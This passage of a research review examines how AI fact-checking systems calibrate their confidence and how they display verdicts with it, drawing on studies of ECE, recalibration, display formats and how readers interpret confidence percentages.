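ECE can be unreliable when the groups are small. If a perfectly calibrated system gives ten verdicts at 80% confidence, there is about a one-in-eight chance that six or fewer will be correct, which would look like a calibration gap of at least 20 points. Meyer and colleagues divided 99 answers into ten groups, so each had only about ten.

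Opposite errors can also cancel out within a group. Suppose half of the verdicts at 80% confidence concern English claims and are right 95% of the time, while the other half concern Hindi claims and are right 65% of the time. Overall, 80% are correct and the measured gap is 0, but the figure is off by 15 points for claims in each language.

Errors in the answer key can make a system look overconfident. Automatic scoring in the trivia experiment marked some correct answers as wrong, for example because "Hazell" didn't match "James Hazell". After the researchers checked the apparent errors by hand and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91% and Claude's from 88% to 92%. Fact-checking labels are harder to correct this way because many of the disputed ones have no obvious right answer.

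### Recalibration

Designers can correct a system's confidence after building it, using claims held out from its training. The simplest method, histogram binning, replaces each confidence figure with the observed share of correct verdicts at that level. In the table above, 60% would become 55%, 80% would become 70% and 95% would become 80%.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to held-out results. It turns a score s into 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))), with a and b chosen to fit the data. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a number T before applying softmax. A T above 1 makes the model less confident without changing its verdict. With two labels and T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%.

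Which scaling method works better can depend on the dataset. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) tested Platt scaling and temperature scaling on question answering with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 4.6 points to 1.3, but temperature scaling hardly changed it. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 38.6 points to 15.4, while Platt scaling reduced it only to 36.3.

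Recalibration also did not make the confidence figures any better at separating correct answers from errors. After Platt scaling on TriviaQA, the ECE was excellent, but the AUROC was 0.495, no better than chance. A reader would have seen figures that were right on average but could not have used them to tell which answers to doubt.

A correction is reliable only if new claims resemble the held-out ones. Suppose designers recalibrate the system in the table to show 80% wherever it originally gave 95%, and an unexpected event then produces 100 such claims. If only 60 of the verdicts are correct, the 80% figure is still 20 points too high. Designers cannot quickly fix this with new examples, because fact-checkers need time to establish the correct verdicts.

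A change in the share of false claims can have the same effect. Suppose designers take the system with 90% accuracy from the earlier example and recalibrate it using a set of claims that is half false. It would then display 90% beside each "false" label. It would still display 90% on a platform where only a tenth of the claims are false, even though only half of its "false" labels there would be right. Updates to the underlying model can also make an old correction obsolete.

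Calibration also varies between languages. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which question-answering models were generally less well calibrated outside English, and recalibrating them with examples from several languages only partly solved the problem. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports a test, also on a task other than fact-checking, in which a model had an ECE of 24 points in both English and German, 41 in Arabic and 50 in Bengali. The model answered correctly 54% of the time in English but only 0.1% of the time in Bengali, so its average confidence in Bengali must have been about 50%. A correction based on its English answers could not have accounted for this drop in accuracy.

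### How well confidence tracks correctness

Tests on fact-checking data have found large errors in stated confidence. Wang and colleagues compared stated confidence with their combined score on three collections of claims, which the models judged without searching for evidence. On scientific claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence had an ECE of 23.5 points, and the combined score had an ECE of 12.9. On claims that require several facts, the combined score reduced GPT-4o-mini's ECE from 39.4 points to 20.8. Even the combined score would be a poor basis for telling a reader that a verdict is "80% sure". The models tested are older, though, and systems that retrieve evidence may be better or worse calibrated.

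Confidence figures from small models may be especially misleading. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 professionally fact-checked claims in 47 languages. The smaller models were more confident but less accurate than the larger ones. Performance gaps were widest for non-English claims and claims from the Global South. Organisations with little money tend to use small models, so their readers could see higher confidence figures beside less accurate verdicts.

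Another multilingual study, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), found a similar pattern in how willing models were to answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused to judge only about 10% of claims, fewer than larger models did, but it was also less accurate, at 63%.

The Lenz study tested newer and much larger models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Lenz Research had no correct verdicts for comparison, so it measured agreement instead of calibration. But the models' disagreements put an upper limit on their accuracy. Each model chose one of five labels, from "true" to "false", and at most one label is best for a given claim. If four models chose the same label and the fifth chose another, at least one model was wrong. If no label had a majority, at least three were wrong.

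Adding up these minimum errors over all 997 claims gives 1,130 wrong verdicts out of 4,985, so at most 77% of the verdicts were correct. The models' average confidence was 9.0 out of 10. The instructions didn't define the confidence scale in percentages, but if 9.0 means 90%, the models were overconfident by at least 12 points. This estimate counts "mostly true" as an error when the best label is "true", and many of the disagreements were that small.

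The models also used the scale differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on 69% of the claims, while Claude Fable 5 did so on 18%. A rating of 9 was below average for Gemini but above average for Claude, so readers could not directly compare the two models' ratings.

The ratings were more informative when considered together. The five models' verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3% of claims when all five rated their confidence at 9 or 10, but on 54% when at least one gave a rating of 6 or lower. Low confidence from any model was a good sign that a claim was contested, although agreement among the others would not prove them right.

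Results outside fact-checking vary widely. In the trivia experiment, stated confidence had an ECE of 2.9 points for DeepSeek and 4.8 for Claude, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. Agreement among repeated answers was worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79. P(True) worked well for Claude but underestimated DeepSeek's accuracy, averaging 78% when 91% of its answers were correct. These results are imprecise because each model made fewer than ten errors, and trivia questions are probably easier than most claims that need checking.

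DeepSeek's figures were less helpful when Meyer and colleagues had it write short biographies and rate its confidence in each factual statement. Its confidence averaged 92% for statements that Wikipedia supported and 83% for those that Wikipedia contradicted. Wikipedia contradicted only five statements, but DeepSeek gave one of them a confidence of at least 90%.

Confident wording can also be uninformative about accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) tested models on exam questions in several languages. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong expressions of certainty, but the two Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whether their wording was strong or weak.

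Stated confidence was least reliable on difficult specialist questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested five large models on three sets of biomedical questions. On the two standard sets, the models answered 87–96% of questions correctly, and some models' confidence predicted correctness well, with AUROCs of up to 0.87. On the specialist set, accuracy fell to 31–58%, and no model had an AUROC above 0.61.

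Larger models did not score better in this test. Qwen3.7-Plus, which has 397 billion parameters, had the best AUROC on the specialist questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about four times as large, scored 0.41, so its confidence tended to be slightly higher when it was wrong. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) studies withholding low-confidence verdicts. A fact-checker that did this with confidence figures like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would do worse than if it withheld verdicts at random.

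## Ways of displaying a verdict and its confidence together

Designers can display a verdict and its confidence together in at least six ways. As an example, suppose a system checks the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. It confirms that Mira founded Acme and was born in Alder, but finds a source that places Alder in Belgium. It concludes with 80% confidence that the claim is false.

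| Format | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Single scale from false to true | 20% true |
| Verdict with a separate percentage | False. Confidence: 80% |
| Verdict with a confidence level | False (high confidence) |
| Hedged wording | This claim is probably false. |
| Mark on the uncertain part | False. Mira founded Acme and was born in Alder, **which is in Belgium**. |
| Count of verified sub-claims | 2 of 3 facts verified |

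Only the first two displays contain the system's figure, and the first does so only for readers who know the scale shows a probability. The marked text shows where the doubt lies but not how much there is. The count looks most favourable to the claim, although the system rated the claim false.

### One scale from false to true

Veracity's reliability score puts the verdict and its confidence on a single scale. One number is easy to read, but a middle score can come from very different evidence.

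To see how, suppose a designer gives "false" a value of 0, "half true" 50 and "true" 100, and displays the average weighted by the system's probabilities:

score = 50 × P(half true) + 100 × P(true)

Veracity's model writes its score directly instead of using this formula, but any single scale has the same limitation. Three states of evidence all come out at 50:

| State of the system | P(false) | P(half true) | P(true) | Score |
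|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure that the claim is half true | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50 |
| Undecided between true and false | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50 |
| No useful evidence | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50 |

If a claim is half true, the reader's next step is to find out what it omits. If the model is undecided because good sources conflict, it makes sense to compare them. If there is no evidence, the reader can only look elsewhere or wait.

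The problem is much smaller near the ends of the scale. Under this formula, a score of 5 means the probability of "false" is between 90% and 95%. At a score of 50, it could be anything from 0% to 50%.

The ambiguity also affects Veracity's advice to share claims that score above 60%. A score of 75 could mean that a claim is certainly accurate except for one detail, or that it has a 25% chance of being completely false. Veracity would recommend sharing the claim in either case. If people shared 100 claims of the second kind, about 25 would be false.

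The number of sources, which Curtis and colleagues also display, can help explain a score. A score of 50% with ten sources is more likely to reflect a conflict or a half-truth than missing evidence. An empty source list is harder to interpret because the model decides whether to search, so it may have searched and found nothing or not searched at all. The paper does not test how users understand the score, and it lists better handling of complex claims as a needed improvement.

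A designer could keep the scale and draw a band on it to show confidence. A narrow band around 50 would mean a confident "half true", while a band from 0 to 100 would mean the system could not reach a verdict. The band would still not show whether evidence was missing or conflicting.

### A verdict with its own confidence

Showing the verdict and the confidence in separate fields avoids this problem, because "Half true, 95%" and "False, 50%" are clearly different results. But a percentage next to a verdict can also be ambiguous. "False, 60%" might mean that 60% of the claim is false and the rest is accurate, or that there is a 60% chance that the claim is false, so four in ten such verdicts will be wrong.

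Reading "60% false" as the share of the content that is false makes little sense for a claim about someone's birthplace, but is much more natural for a long post that mixes true and false statements. "60% chance that this verdict is correct" would be clearer, though it takes up more space. It would still not show how the other 40% is divided among the other verdicts. If most of it is on "half true", the claim probably has something wrong with it either way, but if most of it is on "true", the claim may be entirely accurate.

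In *More Than Just Warnings*, Tang, Rohles and colleagues (2025) tested two displays on 537 people in the United States: a plain "true" or "false", and a pie chart that divided 100% between the two. The chart's percentages were ambiguous. The researchers describe them as the proportion of evidence on each side, but the caption gave the probability that the claim was true. One participant read the percentage in a third way, as an estimate of "how true the article was".

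Each participant read one of six health posts, three true and three false, and rated it from −10 (certainly false) to +10 (certainly true). A simulated AI assistant then gave its assessment with brief reasons, and the participant rated the post again. The assistant was always right, and the percentage it gave for "true" was chosen at random, from 60% to 95% for true posts and from 5% to 40% for false ones.

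Participants moved towards the assistant's view with both displays. The difference between the displays was not statistically significant, but the results are consistent with a difference large enough to matter. Participants found the percentages more informative (p = 0.023) and were more willing to use a system that gave them (p = 0.042). Neither result would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for comparing five ratings.

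Tang and colleagues also report that higher percentages changed readers' opinions more for true posts but made no difference for false ones. They present this as an analysis of people who saw percentages, but the sample sizes implied by their statistics match everyone who read a true or false post, including those who saw only a one-word verdict. If the analysis did include those people, it is weak evidence of how readers respond to the percentage.

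Some participants found percentages near 50% confusing. One said that 60% true and 40% false was "almost like a 50% 50%" and that 80% to 20% would have been more persuasive. The researchers count this as a weakness of the display, but the response is also sensible, since a 60% chance of being right is a weak reason to change one's mind.

Participants could not benefit from that caution because the assistant was never wrong. Those who discounted a 60% assessment ended up further from the truth than those who accepted it. With a calibrated system, 40% of such assessments would be wrong, and discounting them would often help. The experiment therefore left out the situation where a confidence figure should be most useful. Tang and colleagues call for research on how to present a post's credibility and the system's certainty together.

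Confidence levels such as "high", "medium" and "low" avoid suggesting more precision than the system has. If its percentages are off by 10 or 20 points, as in some of the tests on fact-checking data, it may not be able to support more than three levels. The designer has to publish the cut-offs, or readers will guess them. Cut-offs can also give different labels to claims with nearly the same confidence, such as 79% and 80%, which is also a problem with verdicts shown alone.

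Hedged wording fits easily into a chatbot's answer, but people disagree about what the words mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. When the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked members of the public what probability the IPCC's phrase conveyed, the average answer was 62%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). A chatbot that called a claim "very likely false" at 90% confidence could leave many readers thinking the question was fairly open.

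Negative wording can also change how people interpret a probability. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* reports a test in which participants saw a graph of climate-model projections, which ranged from 0.3 to 1 metre of sea-level rise, and completed a sentence by choosing an amount. Most chose an amount outside that range when the sentence described a rise as "unlikely", but they seldom did so when it described a rise as having a small probability. If this carries over to fact-checking, "unlikely to be true" may sound like a firmer rejection than "there is a small chance that this is true", even when the system's figure is the same.

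### A display that readers can adjust

The displays described so far are all fixed. In *Believe it or not* (2018), Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues presented an early exception, the prototype with sliders that Lease describes. They called the approach "mixed-initiative", meaning that the person and the software both contribute to the judgement.

The user enters a claim, and the system finds relevant articles. One model reads each headline and estimates whether the article supports the claim, denies it or is neutral. A second model combines these stances into a prediction, such as 80% confidence that the claim is true. It gives more weight to sources that supported true claims and denied false ones in its training data. When the user corrects a source's reputation or an article's stance, the system immediately recalculates the prediction and its confidence.

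As a simplified example with invented weights, suppose two articles support a claim, with weights of 1.0 and 0.8, and a third denies it, with a weight of 0.4. The total is 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. The second model, a logistic regression, turns a total x into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which gives the claim an 80% chance of being true. If a user distrusts the first source and reduces its weight to zero, the probability falls to 60%. If the user instead notices that the first article denies the claim and changes its sign, the probability falls to 35%, and the system is then 65% confident that the claim is false.

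The sliders show that confidence depends on particular sources. But once a user has moved them, the figure also depends on that user's judgement, so earlier tests of the system's calibration no longer apply. Someone could make the system very confident in a false claim by raising the reputation of every source that supports it. Nguyen and colleagues warn of such "self-constructed echo chambers".

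The participants in the three experiments were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They all judged the same five news claims, including one that Tiger Woods was serving a suspension after failing a drug test.

The first experiment, with 113 people, used static screenshots. One group saw only the articles and their sources, while the other also saw the system's estimates of stance and reputation. Both groups judged each claim, then saw the system's overall prediction and could revise their answers.

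The stance model was right about 70% of the time across its test data, but it did much worse on two of the five claims. It misjudged 80% of the articles for the Tiger Woods claim. Its training data contained many articles that supported a different claim about him, and it had apparently learned to treat his name as a sign of support. Each wrong stance estimate displayed raised the odds of a larger error in the participant's first answer by about 8%, and each correct one lowered those odds by about 5%, although the second effect narrowly missed statistical significance. After participants had seen the overall prediction, the correct stances made no measurable difference, but the wrong ones were still harmful.

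The second experiment gave 109 people a live version of the page, but only 58 could move the sliders. Participants chose "true" or "false", stated how confident they were, and won or lost up to 20 points in proportion to that confidence. Those with sliders scored about 1.7 points more per claim, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.17). They tended to do better on the three claims where the system was less accurate. On the two where it was more accurate, the weaker performers in the slider group did worse than those in the other group.

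In the slider group, 79% of people used the sliders on the first claim, but only about 45% did so on each of the last three. Those who moved them scored no better than those who didn't. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that seeing the prediction change on the first claim may have taught people to question the system later, even without touching the sliders, but the experiment did not test this directly.

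The scoring system also makes the results harder to interpret, because it rewarded exaggerated confidence. Someone with a 60% chance of being right would expect to win 2.4 points by stating 60% and 4 points by stating 100%. A high score could therefore reflect overstated confidence as well as good judgement. The third experiment, with 106 people, compared the task with and without points and found no significant difference.

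The experiments show that people made errors because they followed the system's estimates, and they offer weak evidence that adjustable inputs help when the system is wrong. None of them compared the system's prediction with and without its confidence figure.

One participant complained that they had been completely sure a claim was true and had checked the sources, only to learn that it was false. The researchers think this was the claim that the police officer leading the investigation into the Charlie Hebdo attack had killed himself. None of the articles denied it, but the journalists who supplied the correct answers had judged it exaggerated and labelled it false. The participant needed a verdict for exaggerated claims, which a confidence figure would not have provided.

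### Marking and counting the parts of a claim

Marking the uncertain part of a text can show readers what to check, such as the location of Alder in the Acme example. Marks work less well when the doubt isn't about a particular part of the text, for example when the system may have missed the most important source. Readers may also assume that the system has confirmed everything it left unmarked.

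*Designing Indicators to Combat Fake Media* (Sherman, Redmiles and Stokes, 2020) offers indirect evidence on how to draw such marks. It surveyed 1,456 people about what different labels on videos meant. The labels indicated whether a video really came from the news organisation named as its source, not whether its content was accurate. When the label had a green tick, 48% of respondents thought it also meant that the organisation was trustworthy, compared with 36% when a green border surrounded the video instead. Marks that enclose a particular passage might similarly help readers limit their doubt to that passage.

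A count of verified sub-claims gives a quick impression of how well the evidence covers a text. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a sidebar showing messages such as "5/5 Claims Verified" and a list of sources with a "Made with AI" banner and with no signal. Each of the 81 participants read three short passages, about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated how factual each was from 0 to 10. Some passages were accurate, while others contained fluently written falsehoods, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China.

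| Display | Average rating of false passages | Average rating of true passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Claims-verified sidebar | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

The sidebar produced by far the best discernment, but the researchers had set it by hand to be correct every time, with a high score for every true passage and a score near zero for every false one. The alternative, a "Made with AI" banner, was also weak because it identifies the author but gives no information about accuracy. The experiment therefore did not compare a count with a plain "true" or "false", and a one-word verdict that was always right might have done just as well. Participants also never saw an intermediate result such as "3/5", the kind of count that is hardest to interpret.

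The topics may account for part of the difference. Everyone who saw the sidebar beside a false passage read about matcha, and everyone who saw a true passage with no signal read about quantum computing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test every combination of topic, display and accuracy.

They also built an automatic version, which computes a score called provenance density:

D = C × tanh((1/5) × Σ (Σ w)^1.2)

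The inner sum adds the weights of the sources found for one sub-claim, and the outer sum runs over the sub-claims. A source's weight w is its reputation (0.1, 0.5 or 1) multiplied by the cube of the share of the sub-claim's distinctive words that appear in the search result. To measure consistency, the system generates five answers to the same question, and C is the share of pairs that don't contradict each other. The function tanh keeps the score below 1.

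The formula never divides by the number of sub-claims, so the score is not a density, despite its name. If the answers are fully consistent and each supported sub-claim has one ideal source, a text with all five of its sub-claims supported scores 0.76, while a text with only ten of twenty supported scores 0.96. The score also depends on matching words rather than agreement, so a page that refutes a sub-claim could raise it.

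In a test on 200 questions, another model judged 41 of the model's answers to be wrong. The full score had an AUROC of 0.54 for telling wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The evidence part alone scored 0.47, and consistency alone scored 0.60. The user experiment shows what a correct count could do, but this test suggests that an automatically generated count would often be misleading.

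The word "verified" can mislead readers. In the survey by Sherman and colleagues, one label read "Verified Source: Video published by XYC News". Only 55% of respondents picked the intended meaning, that the label confirmed who had produced the video, and 38% thought it meant that the video was accurate. Just 15% picked only the intended meaning. Replacing "verified" with "confirmed" raised the 55% to 64% and the 15% to 22%, but 38% still thought the label meant that the video was accurate. Readers could make the same mistake with "5/5 Claims Verified" if the system had only found pages that mention the claims.

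### Two-part judgements in other fields

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have long reported a judgement and their confidence in it separately, but they usually use "confidence" to mean the quality of the evidence behind a probability, not the probability itself. Someone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads, while someone who knows nothing about a claim might give it a 50% chance of being true with low confidence. On a fact-checker's display, this kind of confidence would be a third piece of information, in addition to the verdict and the probability that the verdict is correct.

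The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets rules for both parts in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). The standards divide likelihood into seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). "Likely" covers 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%, so an 85% chance is "very likely" in an intelligence report but below the IPCC's threshold for that phrase. The standards also forbid analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

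That rule followed complaints from senior officials who could not tell the two apart. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written in 2019, found that separating them had not ended the confusion. One analyst complained that the agencies were trying to "communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales". In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency had already tried two scales, giving a percentage for the probability that a judgement was valid and a letter for confidence in the source material, but it later dropped the experiment.

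Part of the difficulty is that the same evidence affects both scales. In the paper's example about two fictional countries, an analyst could plausibly say "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence. Saying "almost certainly" with low confidence would be nonsensical, because poor evidence gives the analyst no basis for near-certainty. A fact-checker would face the same overlap. If it has already lowered a verdict's probability from 95% to 70% because its sources are unreliable, adding a "low confidence" label might lead readers to discount the verdict a second time.

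Even experts seem to combine the scales in this way. The IPCC expresses likelihood in phrases with defined probability ranges, and bases confidence on the strength of the evidence and the agreement among scientists. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked contributors to those reports what range of probabilities various combinations of the two conveyed. When "medium confidence" replaced "high confidence", their estimates for both "likely" and "very unlikely" moved towards 50%.

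Many of the experts' ranges also failed to match the IPCC's own definitions:

| Phrase | Ranges that fell within the official one |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The public, who have never read the definitions, would probably do no better. Kause and colleagues draw on Budescu's experiments to suggest printing the numerical range next to the phrase. A fact-checker could likewise write "probably false (about 80%)".

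Other experiments suggest that people can distinguish probability from confidence if they know what kind of confidence is meant. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) divides confidence into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information could change the judgement. Each affected national security professionals' evaluations of high-stakes decisions differently. In a second experiment, people with little experience of assessing uncertainty could consistently distinguish the three when making political forecasts. For the Acme claim, "Probably false (about 80%), based on one source" would therefore be a better display than "Probably false, medium confidence", because readers can see what the second part refers to.

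## What readers take a confidence figure to mean

Even professional fact-checkers can find a bare percentage hard to interpret. In June and July 2024, Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers about the AI tools they used, and eight said that tools need to explain their uncertainty. The percentages they described came from detectors of AI-generated media, which might report 99.9% confidence that a picture is artificial. The interviews are therefore only indirect evidence about confidence in a verdict on a written claim.

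### What fact-checkers do with a percentage

When one fact-checker in India was about 50% sure that an item was AI-generated, a high confidence percentage from the tool made him surer. Others doubted the tool when its figure conflicted with their own sense that "something is off". Five of the ten described cross-checking, for example by running the same video through several detectors.

Four people did not understand how the tools calculated their confidence figures or how to read them. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" If the figures are calibrated, 35 in 100 results at 65% are wrong, compared with 26 in 100 at 74%. Nobody would notice that difference in ordinary use. Someone who checked each result against the correct answer would need about 400 results at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test.

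Another fact-checker said that a figure such as 70% on its own would make him "more sceptical, not less", because he wanted to know the reasons for the doubt. He may have understood the number correctly, since a tool that is wrong three times in ten is of little use to someone who has to publish the result.

*From Trust to Truth* (2025), which draws on interviews in Germany and Ukraine, reports a similar complaint from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Its fact-checkers needed concrete evidence that an image had been manipulated, but the detectors gave them only probabilities. One misleading fact-check among thousands of correct ones can damage an organisation's reputation, and even if a detector's 99% confidence were calibrated, ten of every 1,000 results given that figure would be wrong.

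Publicly available deepfake detectors have confused people who lack the expertise to interpret the results, according to the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, gives "85% human" as an example of such a result. Like "False, 60%", it could be either a probability or a share. It might mean an 85% chance that a human made the content, or that a human made 85% of it.

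*Who Wrote This?* (2026), which covers detectors of AI-written text, lists further possible meanings of "98% AI-generated". The number could be a rank within a reference collection, the share of sentences that look AI-written, a measure of similarity, or a probability calibrated on a very different set of texts. Readers can reasonably ask what such a percentage measures, as the "31% certainty" on the windmill claim also showed.

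### Four readings of "85% confident"

*When Should I Trust This?*, which also had Warren as lead author, studied ordinary chatbot users through interviews, a survey and an experiment. In March 2025, the researchers interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 for an hour each and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects. The mock-ups gave the chatbot's confidence as a percentage, as a label or in the wording of the answer.

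All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others took it as the share of the answer that was right. One said 100% meant the answer was "100% accurate to what the source said". Another thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so the reader "wouldn't need to do that".

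Suppose a chatbot gives an answer containing 20 statements and labels it "85% confident". The four readings lead to different conclusions:

| What the reader takes 85% to mean | What follows for the answer | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is right | 15 in 100 answers like this are wrong | Check it if a mistake would matter |
| Share of the answer that is right | About 3 of the 20 statements are wrong | Find the wrong statements |
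| Fidelity to the source | About 17 of the 20 statements match the source | Check whether the source is reliable |
| Proof of checking | The system has verified the answer | None |

The last reading is the most dangerous because it removes readers' reason to check the claim themselves. Readers may also be more likely to adopt it with a fact-checking system than with a general chatbot, since the system is designed to check claims. A reader could take "False, 80%" to mean that the system had investigated the claim and settled it.

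A subtler mistake is to read the confidence figure as a measure of fidelity to the source. In the Acme example, a system might report exactly what its source says about Alder being in Belgium and still reach the wrong verdict because the source is wrong. A reader who made this mistake would have no reason to trust the verdict less when the source looks doubtful, since the system can copy a doubtful source correctly.

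Several interviewees switched between interpretations during the same conversation. A survey in which people had to choose one definition of confidence could make their understanding look more settled than it is. Eight interviews can show that these interpretations exist, but not how common they are. The interviewees were also all young and used AI at least weekly.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague because nothing showed where the number came from. Preferences also depended on the topic. One interviewee was content with "high confidence" for a simple question but wanted a percentage for a question about a drug. For their own health, they said they would want 100%, a level of confidence that a system could almost never accurately report.

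### Few people ask for the figure

In May 2025 the researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they verified its responses some of the time, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. Most often they looked for more information online, reviewed the chatbot's sources or read what other people had written about the topic. Two of the least common checks were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots.

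The same people said they wanted to know when a chatbot was unsure. Seventy-nine percent considered this important for health questions, 77% for legal matters, and 72% for financial planning. Even for everyday questions such as recipes and trips, 59% did. Only 10.1% thought chatbots gave them "very much" of the information they needed to judge whether a response was trustworthy.

These answers are compatible. People have to think of asking for a confidence level, whereas seeing a displayed one takes no effort. Some may also see little point in asking a system they doubt to rate itself, which would be a sensible objection given how poorly some models do so. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but it suggests that few readers would see a fact-checker's confidence level if it were given only on request.

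People may also have overstated how much they check. The survey relied on their own accounts, and respondents on average neither agreed nor disagreed that they check a response only if it seems obviously false. A confidence figure would be most useful for errors that are not obvious, because readers who check only responses that seem obviously false would otherwise miss them.

### A small effect on first impressions

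The June 2025 experiment had 5,151 participants, all American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Its response was either correct or wrong, and the wrong medical response gave a starting dose five times too high.

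The control group saw only the response. The other five groups saw one of these additions:

- a label giving high or low confidence;
- the same information in a more prominent bubble;
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%;
- icons showing the sources;
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

Participants then rated the response's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Among those who saw some form of confidence, the average rating was 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The difference is small, though statistically reliable because the sample was so large. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one shown high confidence would give the higher rating only about 55% of the time, counting ties as half.

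The low-confidence average is surprisingly high. On the researchers' scale, 3 means "partially accurate" and 4 "mostly accurate", so people still leaned towards believing the response. Read as a probability, 30% confidence means the answer is more likely wrong than right. The average covers labels and wording as well as percentages, but the effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly between formats. Many participants must have ignored the indicator or read it as something other than a probability.

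Participants were poor at recognising errors, rating correct responses 3.77 on average and wrong ones 3.62. This gap was almost exactly the same as the one between high and low confidence. The two effects did not interact significantly, so on average a wrong response with high confidence would have seemed about as accurate as a correct one with low confidence.

Percentages produced the lowest initial trust of any format. Trust was 0.13 standard deviations lower than with confidence labels and 0.16 lower than with source icons, differences that were small but statistically significant. Interviewees liked percentages, but people can prefer a format and still trust the system less when they see it. Lower trust was not necessarily bad, since many of the responses were wrong.

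The specific numbers used could also explain the result. A reader might take "low confidence" to mean 50% or 60%, so "30%" would be lower than the label suggested. "High confidence" might likewise suggest more than 85%. Testing whether people distrust percentages as such would require publishing the cut-offs for the labels and comparing "high (85%)" with "85%".

In many comparisons, people who saw a confidence indicator did not differ significantly from those who saw none. This is weaker evidence against confidence figures than it seems, because the main comparison grouped people who saw high confidence with people who saw low confidence. If high confidence raised trust and low confidence lowered it by the same amount, their average trust would match the control group's even though both indicators had worked.

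The separate comparison of high with low confidence left out the control group, so it doesn't show whether high confidence, low confidence or both influenced people. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast-cancer decision support, compared each level with no score. Low confidence significantly reduced trust, by 0.16 points, while high confidence raised it by a non-significant 0.10. The two estimates are too close in size to show that only low confidence affects trust.

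The researchers also suggest that confidence indicators worked less well for medical questions, where survey respondents most wanted them. Participants trusted the medical responses less overall, but the effect of high or low confidence on accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the three topics. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that people disregard confidence indicators when their health is involved.

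None of the responses was a verdict on a public claim. Few people have firm views about watering a snake plant, but many do about immigration or vaccines, and they might accept or dismiss a confidence figure based on those views. Participants also had nothing to decide after reading the screenshot. Someone choosing whether to share a post might pay more attention to the figure, or might be too rushed to notice it.

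### The penalty for a confident error

The interviewees reacted strongly when the researchers asked them to imagine a high-confidence response that turned out to be wrong. One said, "I'll be very mad", and added that they would probably stop using AI. They found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable.

In the experiment, the next screen showed whether the response was correct, and participants rated their trust again on a five-point scale. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a correct response and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The type of indicator no longer significantly affected trust. It also had no significant effect on whether people said they would use the chatbot again, which depended almost entirely on whether the response was correct.

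High confidence made the fall in trust larger. Averaged over correct and wrong responses, trust dropped by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. The researchers interpret this as a penalty for confident errors, which break an expectation the indicator created.

Part of the penalty may only reflect higher initial trust. Suppose someone's trust in the chatbot starts at 3.4 with high confidence and 3.2 without, and drops to 2.0 in both cases when they learn of the error. Trust falls 0.2 points further with high confidence but ends at the same level. In the experiment, the extra fall was about 0.15 points, similar to the gap that confidence had produced in accuracy ratings before people learned of the error.

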